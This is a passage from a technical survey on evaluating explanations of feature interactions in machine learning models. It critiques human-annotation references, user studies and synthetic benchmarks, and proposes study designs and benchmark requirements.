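These links are much closer to interactions than sentiment ratings are. A contradiction between "women" and "men" requires both words, just as an AND function requires both inputs. But the example shows why a faithful explanation may not match the links. Either pair of opposites is enough for a contradiction, so a model could return 1 if at least one pair is intact and 0 otherwise. While "running" and "walking" are present, masking "women" or "men" doesn't change this model's output, so D for these two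 words is zero. Averaged over all contexts, the Shapley interaction index is 2/3 for each of the two linked pairs. For each of the other four pairs, such as "women" and "walking", it is −1/3 because the two contradictions are redundant. No annotator would link those four pairs, even though the model contains these interactions.

The annotators also saw the correct answer before they started and had to follow rules that tied the relations to it. A contradiction needed at least one antonym, and no other example could have one. In an entailment, synonyms or broader terms had to cover the whole second text. Examples that broke the rules went back for correction. The links therefore justify a known answer, and people who had to find the answer themselves might have relied on other words.

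Annotators agreed less about which spans to link than about how to classify the links. The middle columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, give the probability that a second annotator also made a link the first one made. Spans overlap if they share at least one token on each side. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa for the relation type, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

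| Task and level | Same spans | Overlapping spans | Kappa for relation type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, low | 43% | 54% | 0.86 |
| SNLI, high | 56% | 86% | 0.85 |
| FEVER, low | 45% | 65% | 0.92 |
| FEVER, high | 64% | 87% | 0.71 |

The kappa values overstate the agreement because they cover only links that all three annotators made with exactly the same spans, and because the rules had already excluded some types for each answer. The middle columns are more useful for judging explanations. An explanation that reproduced half of one annotator's low-level links in SNLI would match that annotator better than another trained annotator did. Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe the differences as largely complementary, since people often gave different valid reasons for the same answer. An evaluator who uses one person's links as the reference will count some of those valid reasons as errors.

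SpanEx also includes a method for producing explanations. The method picks the attention head that matters most for the classification, treats the attention between the two texts as a network, and groups tokens with strong connections into spans. Some of the resulting links are sensible, such as the one between "One tan girl" and "a boy" for a contradiction, but others are not, such as the one between "feeling" and "is". Ray Choudhury and colleagues evaluated this method with deletion and retention tests, which do not measure agreement with the human links.

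### Supporting sentences and image regions

HotpotQA, the question-answering dataset used to test SPEX, comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. *SPEX* uses these labels to calculate

Recovery@r = (1/r) Σ |S* ∩ Sᵢ|/|Sᵢ|, summed over the r most important interactions,

where S* is the set of labelled sentences and Sᵢ is the set of sentences in the i-th interaction. With r = 10, SPEX had a higher recovery rate than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf for every number of model runs tested. In one example with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

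The formula mostly tests whether the method found the right sentences, and hardly whether it combined them correctly. Suppose the labelled sentences are 1 and 2, and single sentences count as entries. An explanation whose top two entries are {1, 2} and {1} has a Recovery@2 of 1, but so does one that lists {1} and {2} separately, though it contains no interaction. The formula also ignores the size of each entry's score. If a model relied on a single three-way interaction, the nine negligible entries below it would make up 90 per cent of the result.

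Annotators mark the sentences they think a reader needs to answer a question. A language model may ignore those sentences and answer from its training data, or give a wrong answer that they can't explain. At a minimum, evaluators should exclude questions that the model answered incorrectly or can still answer without the supporting sentences.

Datasets that link words to image regions label pairs more directly. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) uses about 3,500 captioned images from COCO, 8,000 from Flickr30k and 500 from HNC, in which people had drawn boxes around the objects named in the captions. For a word such as "racket", the evaluation measures how much of the total score between the word and all parts of the image falls inside the object's box. The paper's method, based on second derivatives, did better than three alternatives,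 including one that fits a local surrogate model.

Very high and very low values are easy to interpret, but intermediate values are not. Intermediate values often occur when the scores extend to the surroundings of an object, such as the court around a tennis player. If CLIP uses the court to recognise tennis, a faithful explanation should include it, even though this lowers the explanation's agreement with the box.

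Baniecki and colleagues' test with four combined images needs no annotators, because the experimenters know which image shows which object. For the word "banana", positive scores with the banana image count as correct, and so do negative scores with the other images. The result is the sum of the correct scores' absolute values divided by the sum of all absolute values. For example, if the word's scores are +3 with the banana, −1 with a tractor and +1 with a ball, the result is (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8. This is a convincing test of whether a method can identify which word belongs to which object, but it assumes that CLIP matches them correctly. If CLIP matches them wrongly, a faithful explanation would get a low score.

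### A model that uses a shortcut

A model may learn to predict a contradiction whenever the second text contains the word "sleeping". This can work well in training if the people who wrote the examples often used sleep to contradict an activity. Given "A man is running" and "A man is sleeping", such a model might return a probability of 0.9 for contradiction. Masking "running" would not change the probability, while masking "sleeping" would lower it to 0.1.

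Annotators link "running" and "sleeping" as antonyms. In the model, D = 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0, so a faithful explanation shows no interaction and attributes the prediction entirely to "sleeping". It therefore recovers none of the human links, while a program that looks up opposites in a dictionary without ever running the model recovers all of them. An evaluator who chose between the two by their agreement with people would choose the dictionary and miss the model's shortcut. This is a serious weakness, since finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to explain a model.

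Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, make the same point about biased image classifiers. Their experiment also shows how well an explanation can score without any information about the model. They compared explanations that score single pixels with maps of where people look in 50 photos. One explanation was a fake, a blob always in the centre of the image. Its correlation with the human maps was 0.35, higher than that of five of the seven real methods, including Integrated Gradients at 0.19. On a second similarity measure, the blob scored below all seven, so the result depends on the measure. ML-FEM, the most plausible real method, did much worse on the deletion test than Integrated Gradients, which was the least plausible by correlation.

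An equivalent control for interactions would be easy to add. For SpanEx, the control could be the dictionary of opposites, and for HotpotQA it could be a program that picks the sentences with the most words in common with the question. If such a control scores nearly as well as the explanation methods, the test provides very little evidence about whether those methods describe the model.

### Checking that the model shares the human rule

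Annotations are more useful if the model is known to follow the same rule as people. If a model detects contradictions by comparing "running" with "sleeping", an explanation that leaves out this pair is wrong, and comparing it with the human annotations reveals the error. This requires a way to establish which rule the model follows without relying on the explanations under test.

Accuracy alone isn't enough, as the bracket-counting networks showed. DFKI's catalogue relays a recommendation to use only examples that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. This removes cases where the annotators justified a different answer from the model's. In SpanEx, for example, the two models, out of six, that relied least on the relevant links had F1 scores of 86 and 87 per cent on the full FEVER test set but only 69 and 47 per cent on the annotated examples. However, the restriction doesn't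 remove cases where the model uses a shortcut, such as the example above, in which the "sleeping" model is both correct and confident.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues checked more directly whether their models depended on the linked spans. They deleted the spans and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell per deleted token. For comparison, they also deleted either two random phrases or one linked span and a random phrase from the other text. For contradictions in SNLI, low-level antonyms scored 0.215, against 0.043 for two random phrases and 0.049 for one linked span and a random phrase. For entailments, the relevant links scored 0.043 and 0.058, below the 0.076 for one linked span and a random phrase. The check also mostly failed for high-level spans in FEVER, possibly because these long spans contain many irrelevant words. The human links are therefore a much better reference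 for these models on SNLI contradictions than on entailments.

For the "sleeping" model, the result depends on how the random partner is chosen. Deleting "running" and "sleeping" lowers the model's output by 0.8, or 0.4 per token. If the comparison pairs "running" with a random token from the second text, it may delete "running" and "man", which has no effect. The human link then looks important, and the model passes. If the comparison instead pairs "sleeping" with a random token from the first text, the output falls by the same 0.8, and the model fails. Ray Choudhury and colleagues ran both versions and found similar trends, which is evidence against a shortcut that uses only one of the texts.

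Even so, a model can pass both versions without any interaction. If "running" and "sleeping" each add 0.4 to the output separately, deleting both does more damage than deleting either with a random partner, but D is zero. To rule this out, the evaluator can swap words and run the model on four ordinary pairs of sentences:

| First text | Second text | Human rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | sleeping | 0.9 | 0.9 |
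| sleeping | sleeping | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| running | running | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| sleeping | running | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The numbers are the probabilities of contradiction that a model would give if it followed each rule. Adding the first and last rows and subtracting the middle two gives 1.6 for the human rule and 0 for the shortcut. An additive model would also get 0. The test uses no masks, so the inputs look like ordinary text. It also doesn't rely on an explanation method, so it isn't circular. An evaluator could repeat it for many linked pairs and keep only the examples that the model passes.

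By then, however, the evaluator has measured the interaction in the model and no longer needs the human link as the correct answer. The link still helps the evaluator decide where to look. Two ten-word sentences have 100 pairs of words across them, and annotators may link only two or three. But the evaluator can't tell from those links whether an explanation is wrong to report another pair, because the model may combine words that no person would think to combine. The evaluator has to test those pairs on the model as well.

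## User studies

In a user study, participants see actual explanations, unlike annotators, who describe what a good explanation should contain without seeing one. Researchers then record what participants think of the explanations or what they can do with them. Researchers have given participants four kinds of task.

| Task | What success can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate or rank explanations, or say how far they make the model seem trustworthy | People find the explanation clear or convincing | It may reward whatever matches their existing beliefs |
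| Predict the model's output | The explanation gives people usable information about the model | Common sense is enough if the model behaves sensibly |
| Choose the better model or find a fault | The explanation makes differences between models visible | Clues from single inputs may be enough |
| Say in an interview how they read a display | Where people go wrong, and why | A few interviews can't show how common a mistake is |

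Only interviews and thinking aloud during another task are strictly qualitative, because they produce descriptions of people's thinking instead of scores. Ratings are numerical, but they measure opinions. Researchers usually test simulatability by having people predict the model's output, a task that, unlike a rating, has a right answer.

Most experiments with interaction explanations produced rankings or percentages, and date from before Tsang and colleagues called for more advanced user studies in 2021.

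### Splitting the credit for fever and cough

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) reports an early study in which people produced the scores themselves. The 34 participants were recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and didn't need any knowledge of machine learning. They saw a small decision tree that supposedly predicted the risk of a disease. The tree is an AND function. It returns 80 for a person with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, so the average over the four equally common combinations of symptoms is 20. The participants read that a person with both symptoms had gone from the average risk of 20 to 80, and they divided the 60-point increase between the two symptoms.

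SHAP, which scores single inputs by their Shapley values, gives each symptom a score of 30. The average risk is 40 when only the fever or only the cough is known. Each symptom therefore adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 30. Saabas, an older method for trees, follows the order of the splits. This tree splits on fever first, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40.

The equal split was the most common answer. A smaller group gave more credit to fever, and an even smaller group gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the equal split is the most intuitive.

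An equal split is fair for this tree, but the participants' choice of it is weak evidence for SHAP. Any method that treats interchangeable inputs alike also gives 30 and 30, as does a participant who ignores the tree and halves 60. The paper's second tree would have been a harder test, but the participants saw only the first. The second tree adds 10 to the risk whenever the person has a cough, so the output with both symptoms is 90 and the average is 25. SHAP divides the difference of 65 into 35 for cough and 30 for fever, while halving gives 32.5 each.

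Participants also could not give points to the pair. In the first tree, the four-corner difference D is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, so an explanation with interactions gives 20 points to each symptom and 20 to the pair. But someone who looks at the tree may prefer to give the pair all 60, because neither symptom raises the risk above 0 without the other. Fever gets 20 points of its own only because SHAP treats the cough as unknown instead of absent, and few people without training would think of that. The study shows how people divide a joint effect when they have no other choice, but not whether they would choose to divide it.

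### Choosing the better model

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear formula around it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, reports that explanations helped both experts and non-experts with tasks such as choosing between models. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, early tests of LIME had at least 100 people choose which of two classifiers would generalise better, at least 15 try to improve an untrustworthy classifier by changing its features, and 27 look for undesirable correlations that a classifier had learned.

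Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, used the same kind of task for groups of inputs. Their method, ACD, starts with single words or image patches and repeatedly adds the neighbours that change a group's score most. It displays the resulting hierarchy, which for "not very good" shows "very good" as strongly positive and then the whole phrase as negative.

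Singh and colleagues recruited 11 graduate students from their own university who had taken a class in machine learning. For each of three datasets, the students compared a network with a weakened copy, in which the researchers had randomly rearranged some of the weights. This lowered accuracy from 85.8 to 79.8 per cent on film reviews, from 97.7 to 79.6 on handwritten digits and from 42.8 to 32.3 on ImageNet photos. In each comparison, the students saw explanations of two predictions, one that only the first model got right and one that only the second got right, so they couldn't just pick the model with the correct answer. They made three comparisons for each of four explanation methods on each dataset, 36 in all.

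On film reviews, participants beat chance only with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) and contextual decomposition (CD), the method that supplies ACD's scores. ACD did significantly better than Integrated Gradients and occlusion, which measures the fall in output when inputs are missing, but not significantly better than CD. On digits, all methods performed similarly. On ImageNet, participants beat chance only with ACD, but its lead over the other methods was not significant, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15.

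The comparison with CD matters most because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the hierarchy, but eleven students were too few to measure that effect well. They gave 33 answers per method and dataset, and if they had all guessed, they would have had a 4 per cent chance of getting 22 or more right. Those 33 answers also covered only three sets of examples. The sets were the same for all four methods, so a student who had identified the better model from one method's display may have remembered it when shown another.

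The task has an advantage over human annotations because an explanation can't succeed just by being plausible. A display that coloured words by their dictionary meaning would look the same for both models, so the students would have to guess. But a student could recognise the weakened model by strange scores on single words, so success doesn't show that anyone used the interactions.

### Predicting the model's output

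Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE, their hierarchical method, by asking nine Mechanical Turk workers to guess a model's predictions for 100 film reviews. With each review, the workers saw the word or phrase that an explanation method had scored highest, limited to five words because hierarchical methods can return very long phrases. They answered "negative", "positive" or, if they could not guess, "N/A". The coherence score is the share of guesses that match the model's predictions.

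The workers could also read the review. If a model classifies 90 per cent of reviews correctly, a worker who ignores the explanation but understands every review gets a coherence score of 0.90. The explanation matters mainly for the other 10 per cent, so researchers should report the results for those reviews separately. A phrase can also help a worker guess correctly even if its words don't interact in the model.

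The 2016 LIME paper proposed comparing linear explanations with small decision trees in a study with real users. *LIMEtree* (2020) reports a pilot study of this kind. Trees can represent interactions, because the effect of one split can depend on an earlier one. Participants saw both kinds of explanation for the same predictions, in either order, and answered 25 per cent more questions correctly with the trees. This is one of the few results in which people did better with an explanation that could represent interactions than with an additive one. However, one tree covers several classes, whereas LIME explains each class separately, and the trees came with a short tutorial. Either difference could account for some of the improvement.

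A study of search engines shows how much of people's performance can come from prior knowledge. In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) showed each of 30 participants ten sets of five short passages, with bar charts of the words that had supposedly determined the passages' ranking. Participants put the passages in the order they thought the model had chosen and guessed the search query. One of the explanation methods produced random bars. All the methods score single words, so the experiment is useful for study design but provides no evidence about interactions.

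| | Random bars | EXS | RankLIME | RankingSHAP | RankSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of passages (Kendall's tau) | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Similarity of guessed query | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Kendall's tau is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. Five passages form ten pairs, so a tau of 0.23 means that participants ordered 6.15 pairs correctly on average, compared with 5 by guessing and 7.8 with RankSHAP. About two-fifths of RankSHAP's apparent benefit therefore remained when the bars were meaningless. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their existing beliefs about the topics. The paper also overstates the gain over the best rival, RankingSHAP. It reports a 19.1 per cent improvement in ordering, which matches RankSHAP's lead over RankLIME, but by the published scores RankSHAP beat RankingSHAP by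 8 per cent.

Random explanations are a useful control, but they can mislead people. Participants with no bars might have scored higher than 0.23, so a study also needs a group without explanations. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, included a "placebo explanation" in a large experiment on human decisions. Without a placebo, a researcher may credit an explanation with an improvement that any official-looking chart would have produced. In their experiment, scores for single inputs helped only marginally, and in some cases people made worse decisions with them.

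### Trust and persuasion

The 11 students in the ACD study also ranked the four displays by how much each made them trust the model. ACD's average rank on ImageNet was 3.5, where 4 was best. It ranked significantly above all the others on ImageNet and film reviews, but on digits it ranked significantly above only occlusion. Every display explained a correct prediction by the better model, so trust was appropriate, but a method that made people trust every model, including bad ones, would have done just as well.

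Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, used the same ranking task and included an additive method, GradSHAP, which scores a phrase by adding up the scores of its words. They explained a BERT model's judgements of film-review sentences with GradSHAP, ACD and two new methods. One of the new methods, Sampling and Occlusion, measures how much the model's output falls when the phrase is removed, averaged over different neighbouring words. It ranked significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). In a second test, on a network that identifies relations between people and organisations, the other new method ranked significantly above CD and a method that runs the model on the phrase alone. That test included no additive method. The paper does not state how many people took part in either test.

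The result for GradSHAP supports the claim that people prefer displays in which phrases can have their own scores, but it doesn't show that they understood the model better. They may have preferred the displays that matched their own view of the sentences, since Sampling and Occlusion also had the highest correlation with human sentiment ratings of phrases (0.66, compared with 0.60 for GradSHAP and 0.37 for ACD).

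*Can I trust you more?* (2018) describes an even more direct comparison, in which Mechanical Turk workers chose between LIME's single-word scores and an explanation with an interaction. The experimenters used only sentences that the model had classified correctly and for which the interaction and LIME's scores had opposite signs. This made the contrast clear and avoided confusing explanations of the model's mistakes. But when the model is right, the explanation that fits the sentence's meaning usually looks better, whether or not it describes the model's computation, so a preference in either direction measures plausibility.

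A common objection to user studies is that people prefer persuasive explanations to faithful ones. In a pilot study, *Minimalistic Explanations* (Schuessler and Weiß, 2019) showed 20 participants small parts of photos, selected by either a person or LIME, that had supposedly determined the image's label. Participants' trust ratings were 79 per cent higher for the person's selections, although a person can't see which parts a network used. In the *LIMEtree* pilot, all participants called LIME easy or very easy to use, even though they answered fewer questions correctly with it. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which presents a framework for such experiments, reports that participants generally trusted LIME's explanations most. LIME made their decisions less fair by objective measures, but their survey answers suggested otherwise.

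These results are a good reason not to use ratings of trust or ease as evidence of faithfulness. Prediction and fault-finding tasks are less affected by this problem, because a persuasive but false explanation leads to wrong answers when the model departs from common sense. When the model does what people expect, such an explanation leads to correct predictions too. Ratings are still useful for choosing among explanations that have passed a test of faithfulness, since an accurate explanation is little help if people find it too hard to read.

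### Models as stand-ins for people

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers replace them with a program. In an existing test, people see explanations and then predict the model's outputs for new cases. In their iSHAP paper, Xu and colleagues adapt this test by using the explanation's own formula to make the predictions. They randomly combine the features of two real cases into a new case, add up the scores that the explanations gave those features, and compare the sum with the model's output. On a credit dataset, iSHAP reached an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SHAP, LIME and n-Shapley values.

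The test uses a formula in place of a human reader, and the formula adds up the scores without error. For one Covid-19 patient, n-Shapley values produced 2,516 scores. A computer can add them instantly, but a doctor would probably stop before finishing. The test therefore measures the most a reader could learn from an explanation. It doesn't show whether people can use the explanation, but an explanation that fails the test isn't worth trying on people.

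Trained agents, like those of Sun and colleagues, have to learn what the markings in a text mean, which is a little closer to reading. A language model could go further and answer the same questions as a human participant. But it would have prior knowledge, so it would need the same controls as a person, and it might make different mistakes than people do. Researchers would have to compare its answers with people's before relying on it.

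### How people read interaction displays

There is little recent evidence on how people read these displays. A search of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 for "user study comparing feature interaction explanations with additive feature attributions" found only one study from 2024 to 2026 that showed people an interaction display, and it did not compare that display with an additive one. This was one query on one site, so other studies may exist, particularly in psychology and medicine.

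*FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for exploring interactions among several features around one prediction. Users look at the effect of a feature within a subset of the data and then add further features to the subset. In its user study, all participants had a lot of experience with machine learning and knew SHAP. They quickly understood the subset for one feature, but some needed help when more features were added, and they found the display of the interaction effect hardest to understand. Less experienced users would probably struggle with it too.

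In the interviews for *EUCA*, only a few participants could interpret a two-feature heatmap correctly, and one called the graph "less accessible to understand". Another said that a person could read a high chance of diabetes off the heatmap for age and body weight. That is a sensible use of the heatmap, but it doesn't involve the interaction. Suppose the predicted risk is 10 with neither risk factor, 30 with either one and 50 with both. The effects add up, so there is no interaction. If the risk with either one is 20 instead, the interaction D is 50 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 20. The corner for both risk factors is 50 in each case, so the reader has to compare all four corners to find the interaction. A participant who wanted to select age and blood sugar expected that "probably there is some correlation between them". Correlation differs from interaction, since two inputs can interact in a model even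 if they are independent in the data.

Interviews can also reveal misunderstandings that an average rating would hide. *FINCH* included a question about features that help users decide how far to trust the model. Some participants thought it was about validating the model, which explains the mixed answers. At least one participant also mistakenly thought that the tool's display of uncertainty referred to the model's prediction.

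In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about evaluating textual explanations. All nine said that automatic evaluation was becoming popular, but several questioned what the scores meant. One said that "the most important issue is making sense of the score". Another trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgement, which makes the score another measure of plausibility.

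Hossain and colleagues gave 16 people ten minutes with a new interactive interface and ten minutes with a spreadsheet to look for faulty explanations or questionable scores. Participants flagged an average of 2.44 examples with the interactive interface and 1.69 with the spreadsheet (p = 0.04). They acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether the flagged examples were faulty. The higher average could therefore include more false alarms, and planting known faults would have shown whether it did.

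The participants' comments were more informative than the counts. One score measures how strongly an explanation supports the model's answer over the alternatives. The scoring procedure first hides the answer words, and several participants noticed that this sometimes left almost nothing to judge. In one example, the model had called a black shirt white, and hiding the colour words removed most of the evidence that could distinguish the answers. The explanation was bad, but its score of 0.001 was partly due to the scoring procedure, and the average score alone would not have shown this.

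### Design of a sounder study

A better study would begin with a model that contains a known interaction contrary to common sense. For example, an invented model could give people a health-risk score from 0 to 100. It gives 50 to a person who is neither old nor heavy and 70 to a person who is old or heavy but not both. It also gives 50 to a person who is both, though most people would expect a score above 70. The four-corner difference is 50 − 70 − 70 + 50 = −40. The model should have a few other inputs with ordinary effects, so that participants can't guess which pair is unusual.

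Writing the model as a formula avoids any doubt about what it learned. If researchers want a trained network, they can build the odd behaviour into the training data. They would then confirm the interaction by running the network on all four combinations. Jin and colleagues trained a network on ordinary sentences and on isolated words with reversed labels, and it was as accurate as the original.

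One group would get a list of effects that includes the interaction: start at 50, add 20 for old age, add 20 for high body weight, and subtract 40 if both apply. A second group would get the best additive formula, which starts at 60 and gives old age and high weight no effect. To make the lists equally long, the additive one would include another true detail, such as separate effects for two ranges of blood pressure. Both groups would have the same layout, tutorial and time. A third group would get no list, to measure what people expect without an explanation. A fourth would get the interaction list with the −40 attached to the wrong pair of features. If this group did as well as the first, participants would not be using the information about which features interact.

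All groups would then predict the model's score for people they had not seen before. With the numbers in this example, researchers could infer from an answer how the participant read the list.

| Strategy | Neither | Only old | Only heavy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the interaction correctly | 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| Ignores the interaction | 50 | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Takes −40 as the pair's total effect | 50 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
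| Follows the additive list | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The last three strategies all have an average error of 10 points, so researchers should report the answers for "both" separately to show the differences between them. The third strategy confuses the departure from additivity with the total effect, the same confusion that makes the positive D for "bad, awful" misleading.

A perfect reader does better with the interaction list by design, since no additive formula can describe this model. The study would measure how much of that advantage real readers get. It should also include a purely additive model, for which the interaction list's entry for the pair is zero. A perfect reader would do equally well with either list for that model, so any difference among real readers would show how much harder the more complicated explanation is to use.

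The study would have to be much larger than most so far. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another answer the key question correctly, researchers need about 97 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Four groups would need almost 400 people. Asking each person several questions would reduce the number somewhat, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 100 answers from ten people give less information than 100 answers from 100 people.

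The interviews should come after the predictions, because talking about the list could teach participants how to read it. Researchers could select people who gave different answers for "both" and ask them to explain the −40 in their own words. Of those who answered 90, some will have overlooked the −40, and others will have read it correctly but not believed that a person with two risk factors could score the same as a person with none. A clearer display will help only the first group.

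## What a benchmark would need to measure

A test suite can contain interactions without testing explanations of them if it scores each feature separately. One test model in *XAI-Units* takes a number x and a switch c, and outputs w₁x when c = 0 and w₂x when c = 1. The two inputs therefore interact unless the weights are equal. If w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3, x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. With a baseline of zero, the four-corner difference is D = 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4.

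The suite's answer key has no entry for the pair x and c. It gives x a score of 6, the change from adding x when the switch is on. It gives c the change from turning the switch on while x is zero, which is 0 whatever the weights are. Exact Shapley values would be 4 for x and 2 for c, because each input gets half of the interaction, and the suite counts both as errors. In the published results, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling has a mean squared error of 0.073 on this type of model, while Integrated Gradients matches the key exactly. At least part of that gap comes from how the key divides a joint effect, rather than from a mistake about the model.

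Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tests attribution methods on a dataset with 20 inputs and three classes. The label is the class with the highest score after some noise, and the scores are

s₀ = x₀x₁ + x₂, s₁ = x₃x₄ + x₅, s₂ = x₀x₃ + x₁x₄.

The true importance of an input is the absolute value of the input times the slope of the class's score with respect to that input, rescaled so that all importances add up to 1. Suppose x₀, x₁, x₃ and x₄ equal 1, the other inputs are 0, and the label is the third class. Each of the four inputs then has an importance of 1/4. They would also have these importances if s₂ were x₀x₁ + x₃x₄, so the true importances don't show which inputs the function combines.

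General toolkits mostly use one score per feature too. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, define an explanation as a list of weights, one for each feature. Three of the four kinds of label in their suite, XAI-Bench, are sums of separate effects, with no interactions. In the fourth, the features' weights reverse order when the sum of the features changes sign. This makes all the features interact, but the suite has no score for these interactions. OpenXAI, another toolkit, also seems to be built for single features, since all eight metrics that Rawal and colleagues took from it use one importance value per feature.

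*XAI-Units* describes Quantus as a collection of more than 30 metrics to which users can add their own, so someone could add a metric for sets of features even if none is built in. DFKI's VXAI is a reference catalogue rather than software. Its entry on datasets with known answers describes scores for single features but allows any suitable measure of similarity, which could include one for lists of feature pairs.

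*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) represents both the model and the explanation as lists of feature sets, with a contribution for each set. However, none of the explainers it tests detects interactions.

### Requirements

| An explanation method should | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right sets | Planted interactions, some of them overlapping | Precision and recall over exact sets |
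| Raise no false alarms | Additive models | Share of models with a reported interaction |
| Give the right sign and size | Exact values for a declared index and baseline | Share of correct signs, relative squared error |
| Handle orders above two | Planted triples and larger sets | Recall for each order |
| Tell kinds of joint effect apart | Models with synergy, substitution or gating | Share of correct labels for each kind |
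| Cope with correlated inputs | The same model with increasingly correlated data | The scores above at each level of correlation |
| Give stable results | Repeated runs, then retrained models | Overlap of reported sets, spread of scores |
| Run at an acceptable cost | Fixed budgets of model calls | Error at each budget, share of failed runs |
| Help a reader | Predicting the model's output for new cases | Gain over an explanation with the wrong pairs |

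**Sign and size.** Relative squared error, which Thies and colleagues used for ProxySHAP, divides the squared errors by the squared true scores. Unlike a correlation, it also tests whether the scores are the right size. Known values can also expose software errors. *XAI-Units* uses another of its test models to show that the Captum library applied DeepLIFT's normalisation step at the wrong point. Correcting this reduced the error score from 62.9 to 0.

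A higher-order interaction, such as one among three inputs, is a hard test only if tests on pairs of those inputs don't reveal it. Suppose three inputs are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and an absent input is averaged over both values. The product x₁x₂x₃ averages to zero unless all three inputs are present. A detector that tests pairs with every other input absent will miss this interaction, but one that tests them with every other input present will find it.

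A benchmark would need to measure three kinds of joint effect, which are substitution, gating and synergy. Substitution and gating correspond to Oh's "redundant" and "gated" labels, and synergy means that two inputs achieve together what neither achieves alone. Evaluators should set the rule for turning scores into labels before the test, and report each kind separately so that good results on a common kind don't hide failures on a rare one.

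**Correlation.** The suite by Liu and colleagues lets users set the correlation, ρ, between every pair of features. At ρ = 0.5, SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact Shapley values, compared with 0.93 for SHAPR, a version designed for dependent features. But the exact values used conditional replacement, which SHAPR estimates. The suite also offers marginal replacement, so a benchmark's designers have to specify which one defines the correct answer before they can judge which method is better. Varying ρ would also work for testing interactions if the labels were generated with known interactions between pairs of features.

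**Stability.** Katakam repeated each experiment with four random seeds, and the results on the interaction dataset hardly varied. Each seed changed the dataset, the network and the explainer's run together, so the cause of any larger variation would have been unclear. A benchmark should change one of them at a time. If the explainer gives different answers for the same network and input, the variation comes from the explainer's own randomness. After retraining, the explanation should change if the network's interactions did. For example, if an interaction's exact score falls from 2.0 to 1.5, an explainer that still reports 2.0 is wrong. A program that always names the first two features is perfectly stable, so a stability score is only meaningful for methods that are also accurate.

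A benchmark should measure how much computation each method needs. In Katakam's tests, his own method took 0.02 seconds on the interaction dataset and SHAP took 33 seconds. Running time depends on the hardware and the code, so a benchmark should also count model calls and, separately, gradient calculations. It should record failures as well. Carmichael and Scheirer gave five explainers about 2,000 synthetic models, and SHAP explained 91 per cent of them and LIME 39 per cent. LIME failed on the more complicated models, which made its error appear to fall as the number of features grew. Errors are therefore comparable only on models that every method explained.

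Zhou and Shah argue that an explanation should measurably help its reader with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation or auditing a model for fairness. This test should come last, after the other tests have excluded explanations that misdescribe the model.

### Checking the metrics

Researchers need to test a metric before using it to rank explanation methods. A correct explanation must score higher than both a random one and one that names the right features but pairs them incorrectly.

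Some published metrics for single features do not reliably score real explanations above random ones. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, every explainer scored between 0.517 and 0.562 on the monotonicity metric. Random weights scored 0.525, which was better than LIME. Zhou and Shah found a worse case, in which a random ranking scored 0.599 and the real methods scored between 0.342 and 0.521. The metric adds words to an empty text, from the least to the most important, and gives a higher score when the model's output rises steadily. By convention, words that count against the prediction rank lowest, so the metric adds them first when the ranking is good. The output then falls before it rises, which lowers the score. In a random order, the output rises more or less steadily.

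One attempted fix leaves out all words with negative scores. An explainer can exploit this by subtracting a constant from all the scores until only one remains positive, which usually gives it a perfect result.

Carmichael and Scheirer's framework shows what a benchmark needs to detect wrong pairs. It links each true set to every reported set that shares a feature with it, then compares the total contributions within each linked group. An explainer could get a perfect score on this comparison by crediting the whole output to a single set containing every feature, so they also measure how much the linked sets overlap. For each link, they divide the number of shared features by the number of features that appear in at least one of the two sets, then average over the links in each group and over the groups.

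For the two-pair function from the deletion tests, all of the following explanations can have the correct total contribution, but their overlap differs.

| Explanation | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 1 |
| One set of all four features | 1/2 |
| Four single features | 1/2 |
| Right features, wrong pairs | 1/3 |

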